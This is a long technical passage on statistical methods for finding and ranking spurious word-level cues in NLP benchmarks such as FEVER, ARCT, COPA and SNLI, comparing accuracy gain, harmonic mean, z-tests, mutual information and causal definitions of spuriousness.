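Derczynski and colleagues balanced the labels by random subsampling, repeated ten times because a single draw discards more than a third of the claims. They decided against duplicating or upweighting claims from the smaller groups, because either method would inflate the productivity of rare words that occur only in the smallest group. Their figures therefore describe a balanced version of FEVER, where blind guessing scores 33.3%. On the original training split, a cue would have to beat the 55% scored by always answering "supported".

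In a dataset like this, ξ(k) × (π(k) − 1/m) is the gain of a guesser who gives the word's most common label when the word is present and guesses at random when it is absent. A better guesser would also use the word's absence. If "not" is concentrated in refuted claims, claims without it are slightly less likely to be refuted than claims overall. In ARCT and COPA, a word's absence doesn't help, because a word that occurs in neither answer gives no reason to prefer one of them.

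The full gain is easy to calculate when the labels are balanced. Let π_min(k) be the share of the least common label among the claims that contain the word. Since every label has the same total, the label that is rarest among claims with the word must be the most common among claims without it. A guesser who gives this label whenever the word is absent gets 1/m − ξ(k) × π_min(k) of the dataset right from those claims alone. Adding the claims with the word and subtracting the chance level gives:

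full gain(k) = ξ(k) × (π(k) − π_min(k))

The least common label has a share of at most 1/m, so the simple formula gives a lower bound on the full gain. A tighter bound uses the average share of the labels other than the most common one, (1 − π(k)) / (m − 1), which the least common label's share cannot exceed. The full gain is therefore at least m / (m − 1) times the gain given by the simple formula. With two labels the full gain is exactly double, and with three it is at least one and a half times as large.

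For "not" in FEVER, the simple gain is 0.04 × (0.86 − 0.33), or 2.1 points. If the other two labels share the remaining 14% equally, the full gain is 0.04 × (0.86 − 0.07), or 3.2 points. If one of those labels never occurs with "not", the full gain is 3.4 points.

### Ranking by harmonic mean

Derczynski and colleagues wanted a single number for each cue and chose the harmonic mean of utility and coverage. For a utility u(k) and a coverage ξ(k), this is 2 × u(k) × ξ(k) / (u(k) + ξ(k)). They chose it because it gives high values only to cues that are both useful and widespread. Their ranking has six words. The last column below is not theirs and comes from multiplying their rounded figures for utility and coverage:

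| Word | Utility | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.3 |
| an | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| and | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| is | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| not | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| only | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 2.2 |

"Not" and "only" rank last by harmonic mean but first by accuracy gain. Rounding in the published figures could reverse the order of these two words, but it is too small to move them from the top. In the comparison at the start of this section, "not" therefore ranks above "is", because it would add 2.1 points of accuracy rather than 1.3.

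The two rankings disagree because the harmonic mean equals the accuracy gain divided by the average of utility and coverage. A high utility increases this divisor, so a cue with high utility can rank lower by harmonic mean than by accuracy gain. For example, a word with a utility of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.05 gains 2.5 points, while a word with 0.1 for each gains only 1 point but has the higher harmonic mean, 0.10 against 0.09. For a given accuracy gain, the harmonic mean is higher when utility and coverage are closer together.

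The choice of ranking affected what Derczynski and colleagues concluded. They suggested that "not" and "only" might not be the most relevant cues in FEVER, and described the dataset as somewhat free of superficial artifacts, though they acknowledged that this conflicted with earlier work that had predicted FEVER's labels from the claims alone. *FaVIQ* (2021), which introduces a rival fact-checking dataset, ranks FEVER's bigrams by local mutual information, which measures how strongly a bigram is associated with a label and also takes the bigram's frequency into account. In line with the accuracy gain, all the top bigrams for refuted claims contain negative expressions, such as "is only", "incapable of" and "did not".

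"Not" and "only" are the best cues for a guesser who acts only when a word is present. The published figures don't show whether they are also the best for a guesser who uses a word's absence too, because the figures omit the share of the least common label. Using both the presence and absence of "is" could gain anywhere from about 2 to 4.5 points, depending on how the other two labels divide the remaining 62% of the claims containing it.

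Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022), who wrote *CsFEVER and CTKFacts*, also used a harmonic mean, but of coverage and raw productivity, without subtracting the chance level. CsFEVER is a machine translation of FEVER's claims into Czech. These are the top five words in their ranking, together with the most highly ranked negation. The accuracy gains are again new calculations from the published figures:

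| Word | Published rank | Productivity | Coverage | Harmonic mean | Accuracy gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| je ("is") | 1 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.2 |
| v ("in", "at") | 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| se (a reflexive pronoun) | 3 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| byl ("was") | 4 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| na ("on") | 5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| není ("is not") | 21 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.2 |

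The top-ranked word, "je", is almost useless as a cue, since its productivity is within a percentage point of the 33.3% expected of a word unrelated to the label. "Není", ranked 21st, gains about seven times as much accuracy. The published values are rounded, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but "není" stays ahead whatever the unrounded values are, and also when the guesser uses the absence of the word.

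The paper's text gives the productivity of "není" as 0.57, but its table gives 0.91. The lower figure may be the utility, since 0.91 minus a third is close to 0.57. Even if 0.57 were the true productivity, "není" would gain about 0.5 points and still outrank "je".

Using raw productivity makes the harmonic mean a worse guide, because a useless word still scores for matching the label as often as chance. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs in every claim has a productivity of 1/3, a coverage of 1 and a harmonic mean of 0.50. A word that occurs in 30% of claims and always predicts the label has a harmonic mean of only 0.46, even though it raises accuracy 20 points above chance and the first word doesn't raise it at all. Because the negations were missing from the top five, Ullrich and colleagues concluded that they had a limited effect, but the top five by this measure are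 mainly common words.

Negations do not always give larger accuracy gains than other cues. In CTKFacts, a dataset of Czech claims based on news reports, "není" ("is not") gains about 0.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the top-ranked "v". But the capitalised "V" ("In" or "At" at the start of a claim) gains 1.0, with a productivity of 0.44 and a coverage of 0.09.

### Strength and cueness

Hitkul, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Trawling for Trolling*, rank cues by strength, which is coverage multiplied by productivity. Their dataset has 12,490 social media posts and Wikipedia comments in five classes, from normal posts to hate speech. Strength is the same quantity as support in the analysis of shopping data, and differs from the accuracy gain only in leaving out the chance level:

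- Strength: ξ(k) × π(k)
- Accuracy gain: ξ(k) × π(k) − ξ(k)/m

The missing term matters most for common words. In ARCT, the accuracy gain from "not" is 9.9 points in the training split but 1.5 in the test split, although its strength is similar in both (0.43 and 0.40).

Hitkul and colleagues also defined cues more narrowly, counting only words and phrases that occur in a single class. This excludes most of the words that concern other researchers. For example, "not" would not count as a cue in FEVER, because 14% of the claims that contain it have another label. A phrase that occurs in only one class always predicts that class, so its productivity in the usual sense would be 1. Hitkul and colleagues instead describe productivity as the share of posts containing the phrase that their best classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, labelled correctly. The strength they calculate therefore depends on the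 model as well as the dataset.

Hitkul and colleagues give no figures for individual cues, so readers cannot recalculate the ranking from the paper. The top cues include "diagnosed" for normal posts and "die soon" for hate speech. Most of the strongest cues occur in fewer than ten posts, and a phrase in nine posts could add less than a tenth of a point to a model's accuracy. They took the lack of strong cues as evidence that their dataset was largely free of artifacts. They were surprised that swear words didn't top the list for the profanity class, and suggested that such words also occur in insults and hate speech. But a swear word that occurs in several classes can still be much more common in one of them, which cannot be detected using their definition.

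A fourth score, which Huang and Zhu (2021) call cueness in *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models*, accounts for whether a cue carries over from the training split to the test split. Among the training items that contain a feature, they measure how far the labels are from evenly distributed by averaging the squared differences. They then divide the result by a number that grows with the difference between the label proportions in the training and test splits.

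This deals with a weakness of pooled figures like the 61% for "not" in ARCT, but the penalty is mild. The divisor is the exponential of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the measure of difference used here. With natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed 0.69, so the divisor is never more than 2. A word that always marked the right answer in training and always marked the wrong one in the test would keep half its cueness, even though anyone who relied on it would do worse than chance.

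Cueness also ranks COPA's words differently. Huang and Zhu's top four are "went", "got", "for" and "with", none of which is among the five words with the highest coverage. Their formula uses label counts, but they report the scores as percentages, which suggests that they used proportions. If so, frequency matters only in that a feature must occur at least five times, and a rare word with very uneven labels will rank above a common word with slightly uneven ones. They also split each multiple-choice question into one true-or-false item per option. A word that occurs in both answers to a COPA question then counts once as true and once as false, which makes common words look less informative than they are.

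Huang and Zhu noticed the problem with leaving out frequency when they added up the top five scores for each of ten datasets. SWAG, a benchmark on choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, appeared fairly free of spurious cues, although models did very well on it without seeing the context. They explained that SWAG had more cues than the other nine datasets combined, so the top five did not represent the total well. Adding up accuracy gains would not solve this problem either, since several cues can apply to the same item.

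### The same formula in rule learning

The accuracy gain has a close relative in rule learning, a branch of data analysis that searches for conditions that make an outcome more likely. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) gives the formula for weighted relative accuracy:

WRAcc = p(Cond) × (p(Class | Cond) − p(Class))

Here p(Cond) is the share of cases that meet the condition, p(Class | Cond) is the share of those cases that belong to the class, and p(Class) is the share of all cases that belong to the class. If the condition is that a claim contains a certain word, p(Cond) is the word's coverage and p(Class | Cond) is its productivity. With m equally frequent labels, p(Class) is 1/m, and weighted relative accuracy equals the accuracy gain.

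Weighted relative accuracy and accuracy gain can differ when the labels are not balanced. In Hitkul and colleagues' dataset, 40% of posts are normal and about 4% are hate speech. A word might occur in 1% of posts, of which 30% are hate speech and 40% are normal. Hate speech is about eight times as common in those posts as in the whole dataset, so the word's weighted relative accuracy for hate speech is positive. But a guesser trying to get the highest score would label those posts normal with or without the word, so the accuracy gain is zero. Weighted relative accuracy is better for finding words associated with a rare label, while accuracy gain is better for finding words that could have raised a score.

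Rule learning also has measures that adjust how much coverage counts. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) describes a family of them that raise coverage to a power before multiplying it by the difference from the average. A power of 1 gives weighted relative accuracy, and a power of 0 ignores coverage. Higher powers favour common words more. In the FEVER table, "is" would rank above "not" only at a power of about 1.25 or more. Only with a power of 1 is the result a gain in accuracy, so a researcher who chooses another power needs a separate reason for it.

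Another approach ranks cues by productivity and uses coverage only to break ties. *Accelerating System-Level Debug Using Rule Learning and Subgroup Discovery Techniques* (2022) defines such an order and notes that it is not equivalent to ranking by weighted relative accuracy. This order would be a poor way to find influential cues in FEVER. Of the 14,320 words and bigrams that Derczynski and colleagues examined, 12,126 occur with only one label, so these have a productivity of 1 and would rank above "not" and "only". None of the 12,126 has a coverage above 0.01, which limits the gain from each to 0.7 points.

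Researchers still use weighted relative accuracy to select rules. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026) applies it to models of chemical reactions, and warns that a positive score is not a test of statistical significance. A positive accuracy gain is not a test of significance either. In a balanced dataset with one text per item, productivity is never below 1/m, so no word can have a negative gain. A word that occurs in a single claim has a productivity of 1 and a positive gain, even if it has nothing to do with the label.

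## Telling a real cue from a chance pattern

A rare word can have perfect productivity by chance, which helps explain why 12,126 of the 14,320 candidate cues that Derczynski and colleagues examined in FEVER occur with only one label. With three equally frequent labels, a word unrelated to the label has a 1 in 3 chance of occurring with only one label if it appears in two claims, and a 1 in 81 chance if it appears in five. If all 14,320 candidates were unrelated to the label and appeared in five claims each, about 177 would still occur with only one label.

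New data distinguishes a real cue from a chance pattern. If annotators tend to write "not" in false claims, their next thousand claims will show the same tendency. A phrase that occurred in three refuted claims by chance doesn't reflect any such tendency, so a model that learned it from the training split would gain nothing on the test split.

### Testing thousands of words at once

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability that a word unrelated to the label would look at least as predictive as the observed one. Researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.01. At that level, an unrelated word has a 1% chance of passing, so a search through 28,000 unrelated words would produce about 280 false alarms. As *You've Changed* (2025) points out, this risk is greatest when researchers have no planned hypotheses, as is usual in a search for cues.

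The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 28,000 words and a level of 0.01, each word needs a p-value below 0.01/28,000, or about 0.00000036. The chance of even one false positive in the whole search is then at most 1%, no matter how often the words occur together. However, many weak but real cues no longer pass this stricter threshold.

A milder alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies to word-level comparisons of language models' answers. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the words that pass. The researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, compares the i-th with 0.01 × i/N, and accepts every word up to the last one whose p-value falls below its limit. This works well for listing suspicious words to inspect, if a few mistakes are tolerable, but Bonferroni is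 safer for claiming that a particular word is a cue.

### The z-test

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, test each word with a standard formula:

z = (p − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of items to which the cue applies, p is the share of them with the label in question, and p0 is the share expected by chance. When that label is the one the cue predicts, p is the cue's productivity and n is its applicability. The denominator is the standard deviation of p for a word unrelated to the label, so z is the number of standard deviations by which p exceeds p0. A single test at the 0.01 level requires a z of 2.33, and a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words raises this to 4.96.

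Within one dataset, z ranks cues by utility times the square root of coverage, while the accuracy gain is utility times coverage. A dataset four times as large would double every z and leave the accuracy gains unchanged. So a pattern can be small even when a high z is strong evidence that it is real. In a balanced sample of FEVER, for example, the word "a" has a z of about 10 even though its productivity is only 0.36.

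The figures that Niven and Kao published for "not" in ARCT give these results:

| Split | Applicable items | Productivity | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 799 | 0.65 | 8.5 |
| Validation | 139 | 0.62 | 2.8 |
| Test | 342 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

In the training split, the result would remain statistically significant after correcting for any realistic number of candidate words. The test split needs no correction, because "not" had already been identified in the training data. But even without one, an unrelated word would do at least as well in the test split about 23% of the time.

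A word with a low z may still be related to the label. With 342 items, the 95% confidence interval for the productivity of "not" runs from about 0.47 to 0.57, so a modest tendency could have gone undetected. But the drop from 0.65 to 0.52 is about four standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. The association between "not" and correct warrants was evidently weaker in the test split, drawn from 2017 debates, than in the training split, drawn from earlier ones.

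The evidence is much weaker for the five COPA words with the highest coverage. A word can mark either answer, so the test is two-sided, and z is negative for words that mark the wrong answer. The values are −2.1 for "the", −1.8 for "to", 1.8 for "was", 1.6 for "a" and 0.7 for "in". At the lenient level of 0.05, a word tested alone needs a z of at least 1.96 in either direction, and each word needs 2.58 when five are tested. Only "the" passes without this correction, and none passes with it. A word unrelated to the answer would be at least as uneven as "a", the main example in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, about 12% of the time.

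### Weak cues that add up

None of the five words passes the test, but RoBERTa still averaged 59.6% on COPA's 500 test items when it saw only the two answers. The same formula, with p as the accuracy, gives a z of 4.3, so the answers do contain some information about which one is correct.

Many weak cues can together produce such a result. Suppose a dataset with two candidate answers has 500 training items and 201 independent cues, each of which applies to every item and has a productivity of 0.52. A typical cue would have a z of about 0.9, and with a Bonferroni correction the test would most likely detect none of them. But a model could take a majority vote, counting each cue as a vote for the answer it favoured in the training items. About 81% of the cues would have favoured the same answer in training as they do in general, and the vote would be correct on roughly 64% of new items. This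 example is simplified, since real cues overlap and apply to fewer items, but it shows that a dataset can pass a word-by-word test and still contain cues that together predict many of its answers.

In SNLI, too, words in combination give a much stronger cue than any single word. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained BERT on hypotheses alone and tested its predictions as another feature. The strongest single word, "outside", had a z-statistic of 102, while BERT's predictions had z-statistics from 422 to 436, depending on the label. Part of that difference may come from memorisation, because they trained BERT on the same dataset.

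### How a writer's habits become cues

Gardner and colleagues also propose a simple model of how a dataset becomes biased. A writer thinks of an item at random from an unbiased pool, in which a word such as "amazing" is equally common with both labels. If the word appears with the label the writer doesn't associate with it, they discard the item with probability r and think of another. The researchers suggest only that the model's results resemble those of many known biases, not that people write this way.

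Among the items with the word, half have the expected label and the writer keeps all of them. The other half have the unexpected label, and a share 1 − r of those survive. The share of surviving items with the expected label is therefore:

p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r)

With no bias, p is 0.5, and it rises to 1 as r approaches 1. The formula can also be solved for r. The productivity of 0.65 for "not" in ARCT's training split corresponds to an r of 0.46, as if the writers had discarded nearly half of the items in which "not" was in the wrong warrant. With three labels and an equal rejection rate for the two unexpected ones, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). The productivity of 0.86 for "not" in FEVER then corresponds to an r of 0.92.

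A milder bias is surprisingly hard to detect. If r is 0.2, p is 1/1.8, or 0.556. Putting this into the z-test with a p0 of 0.5 gives an expected z of √n/9, so the number of applicable items needed is 81 times the square of the required z:

- For one word chosen in advance, with a required z of 2.33, about 440 items.
- For 28,000 words with a Bonferroni correction, with a required z of 4.96, about 2,000 items.

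At these sizes the cue has only an even chance of passing, because its observed share will fall below the expected one about half the time. For a 90% chance after the correction, it must apply to about 3,100 items. (The variance formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares p(1 − p), apparently by mistake, so these figures use the standard one.) ARCT's training split has 1,210 items. COPA has 500, and its most widespread word applies to 106 of them, so if a writer had rejected one in five unwanted items, the test could not reliably have found any of the affected words.

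Collecting more items in the same way makes such a cue easier to detect but doesn't weaken it. The expected p stays at 1/(2 − r), while the detection threshold for p falls towards 0.5. Adding writers helps only if their habits differ. Gardner and colleagues expect uncorrelated habits to cancel out across a large group, but shared habits, such as those that come from the instructions, will remain.

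### What the test finds in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to all 28,000 words in SNLI, with a p0 of one third, a significance level of 0.01 and a Bonferroni correction. They found a very large number of significant words, including many that earlier studies had missed. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These are common words with only slightly uneven labels. Under this test, a word that occurs 100 times is significant if it appears with one label about 57% of the time, while the threshold for a word that occurs 100,000 times is only 34.1%.

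To check whether such small deviations affect a model, they gave one-word inputs to a version of ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the probability that ALBERT assigned to their label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

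The z-test assumes that items are independent, but those in SNLI are not, because many hypotheses come from the same worker. The formula can therefore count dozens of uses of one person's favourite phrase as separate evidence. Gardner and colleagues also counted every appearance of a word, even when it occurred twice in one example. Both problems make the z values somewhat too high. This matters little for a word like "outside", but some words just above the threshold may reflect only the habits of a few prolific workers.

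The number of significant words is also a poor basis for comparing datasets of different sizes. When Gardner and colleagues took a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words were significant, although the writers and their habits were the same. The same caution applies to *CKBP v2*, in which Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) tested about 5,000 commonsense statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. Only 22% were plausible, so they set p0 to each label's actual share, and they ignored words with fewer than 20 occurrences. They found 83 significant words out of 3,852 and concluded that the dataset had relatively few artifacts.

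Most of the 83 words are probably real cues, since the correction makes even one false alarm unlikely. But the test could have missed many others. Because 78% of the statements are implausible anyway, a word that occurred only in implausible ones would need about 75 occurrences to be significant.

Wu and colleagues turned the test into a filter. As a dataset is built in batches, the filter rejects any new item that contains one of the 20 features with the highest z for that item's label. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) applied it in *FinNLI* to financial inference items written by the language model Llama 3.1. The highest z fell from 94.7, for "may" in neutral hypotheses, to 35.2, for high word overlap between premise and hypothesis in entailed pairs. Both values are far above any reasonable threshold, so the filter weakened the cues but did not remove them.

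Their list of the ten strongest features before filtering includes "flu" and "actors", next to "influence" and "factors". The most likely explanation is that the software also found the shorter words inside the longer ones. A significant result shows that a pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but several significant patterns can come from the same cue.

### Mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares a label's share of the items containing a word, p(l|w), with its share of the whole dataset, p(l). It is calculated as log(p(l|w)/p(l)). If the labels are balanced, PMI ranks words in the same order as productivity, so words that occur only once rank highest. Researchers who use PMI usually set a minimum word frequency, but Gardner and colleagues object that any cut-off is arbitrary.

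Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, wanted cues that were both frequent and predictive. They used local mutual information (LMI), which multiplies PMI by the frequency with which the word and label occur together:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l|w)/p(l))

They applied it to bigrams in FEVER's claims. These are four of the ten highest for refuted claims in the training split:

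| Bigram | LMI (millionths) | Share refuted, training | Share refuted, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 721 | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 638 | 87% | 97% |
| to be | 438 | 50% | 65% |

"Yet to" predicts the label better than "did not", but "did not" has a higher LMI because it appears in about twice as many refuted claims. "To be" is also on the list, although only 50% of the claims containing it are refuted, because it is common and only 20% of all training claims are refuted.

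A chance pattern would be unlikely to recur in the development split, but all four bigrams are still associated with refuted claims there. Their higher percentages don't mean that the cues are stronger, because refuted claims make up a third of the development split, a larger share than in the training split. The bigram "wyatt earp" was among the top ten for claims that the evidence doesn't settle, but it never occurs in the development split. Schuster and colleagues found that the label shares of the top 50 to 100 bigrams for supported and refuted claims were well correlated between the two splits, and that the correlation fell further down the list.

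LMI has no threshold that separates real cues from chance, so *AmbiFC* (2021), a fact-checking dataset based on people's real questions, also requires each bigram to occur at least 50 times. Another fact-checking dataset, *FEVEROUS* (2021), uses a rescaled version of PMI and finds no strong link between the words in its claims and the verdicts. Many weak cues could still add up, but a model that saw only the claims scored 58%, compared with 56% for always giving the most frequent verdict.

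### Usable information

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from a text. Encrypting a text doesn't remove the information in it, but it does make that information useless to BERT. To measure the usable part, they fine-tune one copy of the model on the texts and another on empty inputs, from which it can learn only how common each label is. For each item in a held-out set, they compare the probabilities that the two copies give to the correct label:

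information = log2(probability with the text) − log2(probability without the text)

The average over all items is the usable information in bits. With three equally frequent labels, the maximum is log2(3), or 1.58 bits.

In SNLI, the full sentence pairs gave BERT between 1.06 and 1.31 bits of usable information, depending on the label. The hypotheses alone gave 0.55 to 0.59 bits, and the premises alone gave almost nothing. Nearly half of the usable information was therefore available without the premise. This method can detect weak cues that add up, because the model combines them. Chance patterns in the training split don't raise the result, because they don't help on held-out items.

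Ethayarajh and colleagues test a single word by deleting it from the items that contain it and measuring how much the model's average information about the correct label falls. Words the model depends on rank high, even if they are rare. In a hate speech dataset, the fifth-ranked token for harmless posts appears to be a username or hashtag. Testing groups of words can reveal more. When the researchers deleted everything from the posts except 50 potentially offensive words, 0.49 of the original 0.72 bits of information remained.

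### Two verdicts on FEVER

Derczynski and colleagues based their favourable verdict on FEVER on the harmonic-mean ranking, which put common words such as "to" and "an" first. Their other measure, dataset-weighted cue information (DCI), put "only" and "not" first, in agreement with the LMI results. For a cue k and a pair of labels, it is:

DCI(k) = sqrt((1 − H(k)) × ξ(k)^(1/3))

H(k) is the entropy of the two labels among the claims with the cue, adjusted for how common each label is. It is 0 if all those claims have the same label and 1 if they are evenly divided. The formula uses the cube root of the coverage ξ(k) to shrink the differences between common and rare words, so "is", which has eight times the coverage of "not", gets only twice the weight.

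The table compares the measures for "is", "not" and an invented word that occurs in one claim, in a balanced sample of 89,325 claims. The DCI for "not" is the published value. The other PMI, LMI, z and DCI values were calculated for this report from rounded figures, and the DCI for "is" assumes that its two less common labels are equally frequent.

| Measure | Word in one claim | "is" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
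| Productivity | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| PMI (bits) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| LMI (bits) | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| z | 1.4 | 16 | 67 |
| DCI | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.00002 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Accuracy gain in points | 0.0007 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

DCI identifies "not" as the strongest of the three, but it ranks a word seen once above "is", so it does not filter out chance patterns. Only z has a threshold for doing that.

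The conflict comes from the harmonic mean, which cannot exceed twice the smaller of its two numbers. A cue that covers 4% of the claims therefore cannot score above 0.08, even if it is always right. FEVER's most predictive words all have low coverage, so this ranking makes them all look minor. Derczynski and colleagues attributed the conflict to a difference between measures based on mutual information and those based on frequency, but the accuracy gain is also based on frequencies and, like DCI, it ranks "not" above "is".

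A list of the strongest single words would understate the problem, because FEVER's annotators negated claims in many ways. "Yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to" are each rare, but a model can learn them all. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, BERT scored 61.7% when it saw only the claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa scored 61.5% from the claims alone, and 79.1% when it had to choose only between supported and refuted.

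Some of BERT's accuracy from the claims alone could come from knowledge rather than cues, since BERT learned from Wikipedia, the source of the claims. Schuster and colleagues tested this with an older model, InferSent, which represents each word as a list of numbers. InferSent scored 57.3% from the claims alone when those numbers were derived from a large body of text, and still scored 54.1% when they were random and so carried no knowledge of the world.

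## When a predictive word counts as spurious

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* reports that 84% of the uses of "cat" in SNLI are in contradictions, as are 84% of the uses of "no", so the two words have the same productivity. Negation is likely to go with contradiction in any collection of sentences. The link between "cat" and contradiction, however, probably comes from the many photographs of dogs behind SNLI's captions, as Gururangan and colleagues suggest, because a writer can make a caption about a dog false by changing the dog to a cat. Productivity and coverage measure how well a word predicts the label, but they don't show whether the link comes from language in general or from the photographs used to build the dataset.

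Researchers often call such cues spurious without defining the term. In statistics, a spurious correlation is not causal but arises from coincidence or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. In far more papers, the objection was that a correlation fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), is harmful (28%) or is one a person would not use (18%). Some papers included more than one of these objections.

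The objections can conflict. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) point out that "amazing" reflects a real fact about how people express praise, but still misleads a model when the writer is sarcastic. A useful definition should make clear whether each of these words counts as spurious: "amazing", "pizza" in restaurant reviews by people who like pizza, "not" in contradictions, and "cat" in SNLI's contradictions.

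### The case against every single-word correlation

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single simple feature carries information about the label. If the features are words and there are m labels, each label must account for exactly 1/m of the items containing any given word. Any departure from that share is spurious, whatever caused it. Their argument has four steps:

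1. Context can reverse what a word contributes. "Amazing" can appear in a negated, metaphorical or sarcastic sentence.
2. A competent reader therefore does not judge a review by the presence of "amazing" alone.
3. A test of understanding should reward only what requires understanding. If one word is enough to beat chance, a model can score points by knowing how often reviewers use that word.
4. In such a test, every correlation between a single word and the label is therefore spurious.

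By this standard, all four words are spurious. Gardner and colleagues make clear, however, that whether a word counts as spurious depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately should use "amazing", but testing whether a machine understands how people express opinions requires controlling for it.

The first step shows only that context *can* reverse a word's meaning, and most people who write "amazing" in a review mean it as praise. The requirement of an exactly even split comes from the third step, which is about the purpose of a test, not from any fact about English.

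Schwartz and Stanovsky dispute the second step, arguing that competent readers rely on the usual meaning of a word or question when the context is missing. Asked who the president of the United States is, most people would name the current one, although the right answer is different if the conversation is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. This is a good reason to let a model learn what is usual, but it is a weaker objection to a test whose items supply the context, because a competent reader will then use that context.

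### Whether changing the word changes the answer

Under the causal criterion, whether a correlation is spurious depends on how it arose. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give the example of a classifier that detects a diagnosis from doctors' notes. Some hospitals see the condition more often than others, and each has its own style of notes. The classifier learns to treat formatting marks as signs of disease, and its accuracy drops at hospitals that were not in its training data. The hospital is a confounder, a factor that affects both the text and how common the label is. The classifier relies on this confounder if its prediction would change had the same patient's notes come from a different hospital.

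Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this question into a definition. Let Z be the factor that should not matter, and X(z) the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for all values z and z′:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) applies the idea to the correct label itself. A label is invariant to a word if replacing only that word never changes the correct label. In the causal sense, a word's correlation with a label is spurious if the word predicts the label even though the label is invariant to it. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentence favourable, so "pizza" is spurious. Changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes the sentence unfavourable, so "amazing" is not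 spurious. Removing "not" often changes the label too, so "not" isn't spurious either.

"Cat" is harder to classify because the label depends on it in some items but not in others. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "Two cats are running" is a contradiction, and changing "cats" to "dogs" makes it true. But "The cats are asleep on a couch" is false whichever animal it mentions. Schwartz and Stanovsky use "cat" as an example of a cue that predicts a label for no apparent reason, yet in the first hypothesis the word affects the label through its relation to the premise. The spurious part is the correlation between "cat" and the label when the premise is ignored, which comes from the choice of photographs and the habits of the writers. A model that relies on this correlation can go wrong.

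Applying the causal criterion requires assumptions about what causes what. Veitch and colleagues note that nobody can check invariance directly, because the alternative texts do not exist. They derive conditions that researchers can check in ordinary data, but these depend on the direction of causation:

- When the text causes the label, as when a product review earns votes for being helpful, and a confounder links Z to the label, an invariant predictor's output must be independent of Z.
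- When the label causes the text, as when a film's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes, the output must be independent of Z among items with the same label.

An invariant predictor of star ratings can therefore rate comedies above horror films on average if comedies have higher true ratings, but it must not rate comedies higher among films with the same true rating. Enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations are spurious for a given application, even when a causal model is available.

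A non-causal correlation can also be reliable. In Bell and Wang's example, the range of the tides predicts how bright the night will be because both depend on the phase of the moon. Eisenstein answers that non-causal correlations are less likely to hold in new data, because how often people say something changes more easily than what their words mean.

### Eisenstein's toy grammar

To compare the two criteria, Eisenstein uses a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. In a version with two words for each position, a sentence has a food ("pizza" or "sushi"), a verb ("was" or "wasn't") and an adjective ("delicious" or "disappointing"). Only the verb and the adjective determine the label, and half the sentences are favourable. Three numbers control how often the words occur together:

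- α links the food to the opinion. The share of pizza sentences that are favourable is (1 + α)/2, and the share of sushi sentences is (1 − α)/2.
- β₊ is the share of favourable sentences that say "was delicious". The others say "wasn't disappointing".
- β₋ is the share of unfavourable sentences that say "was disappointing". The others say "wasn't delicious".

Suppose α is 0.6, β₊ is 0.9 and β₋ is 0.6. A typical set of 200 sentences then contains:

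| Ending | Label | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | favourable | 90 |
| wasn't disappointing | favourable | 10 |
| was disappointing | unfavourable | 60 |
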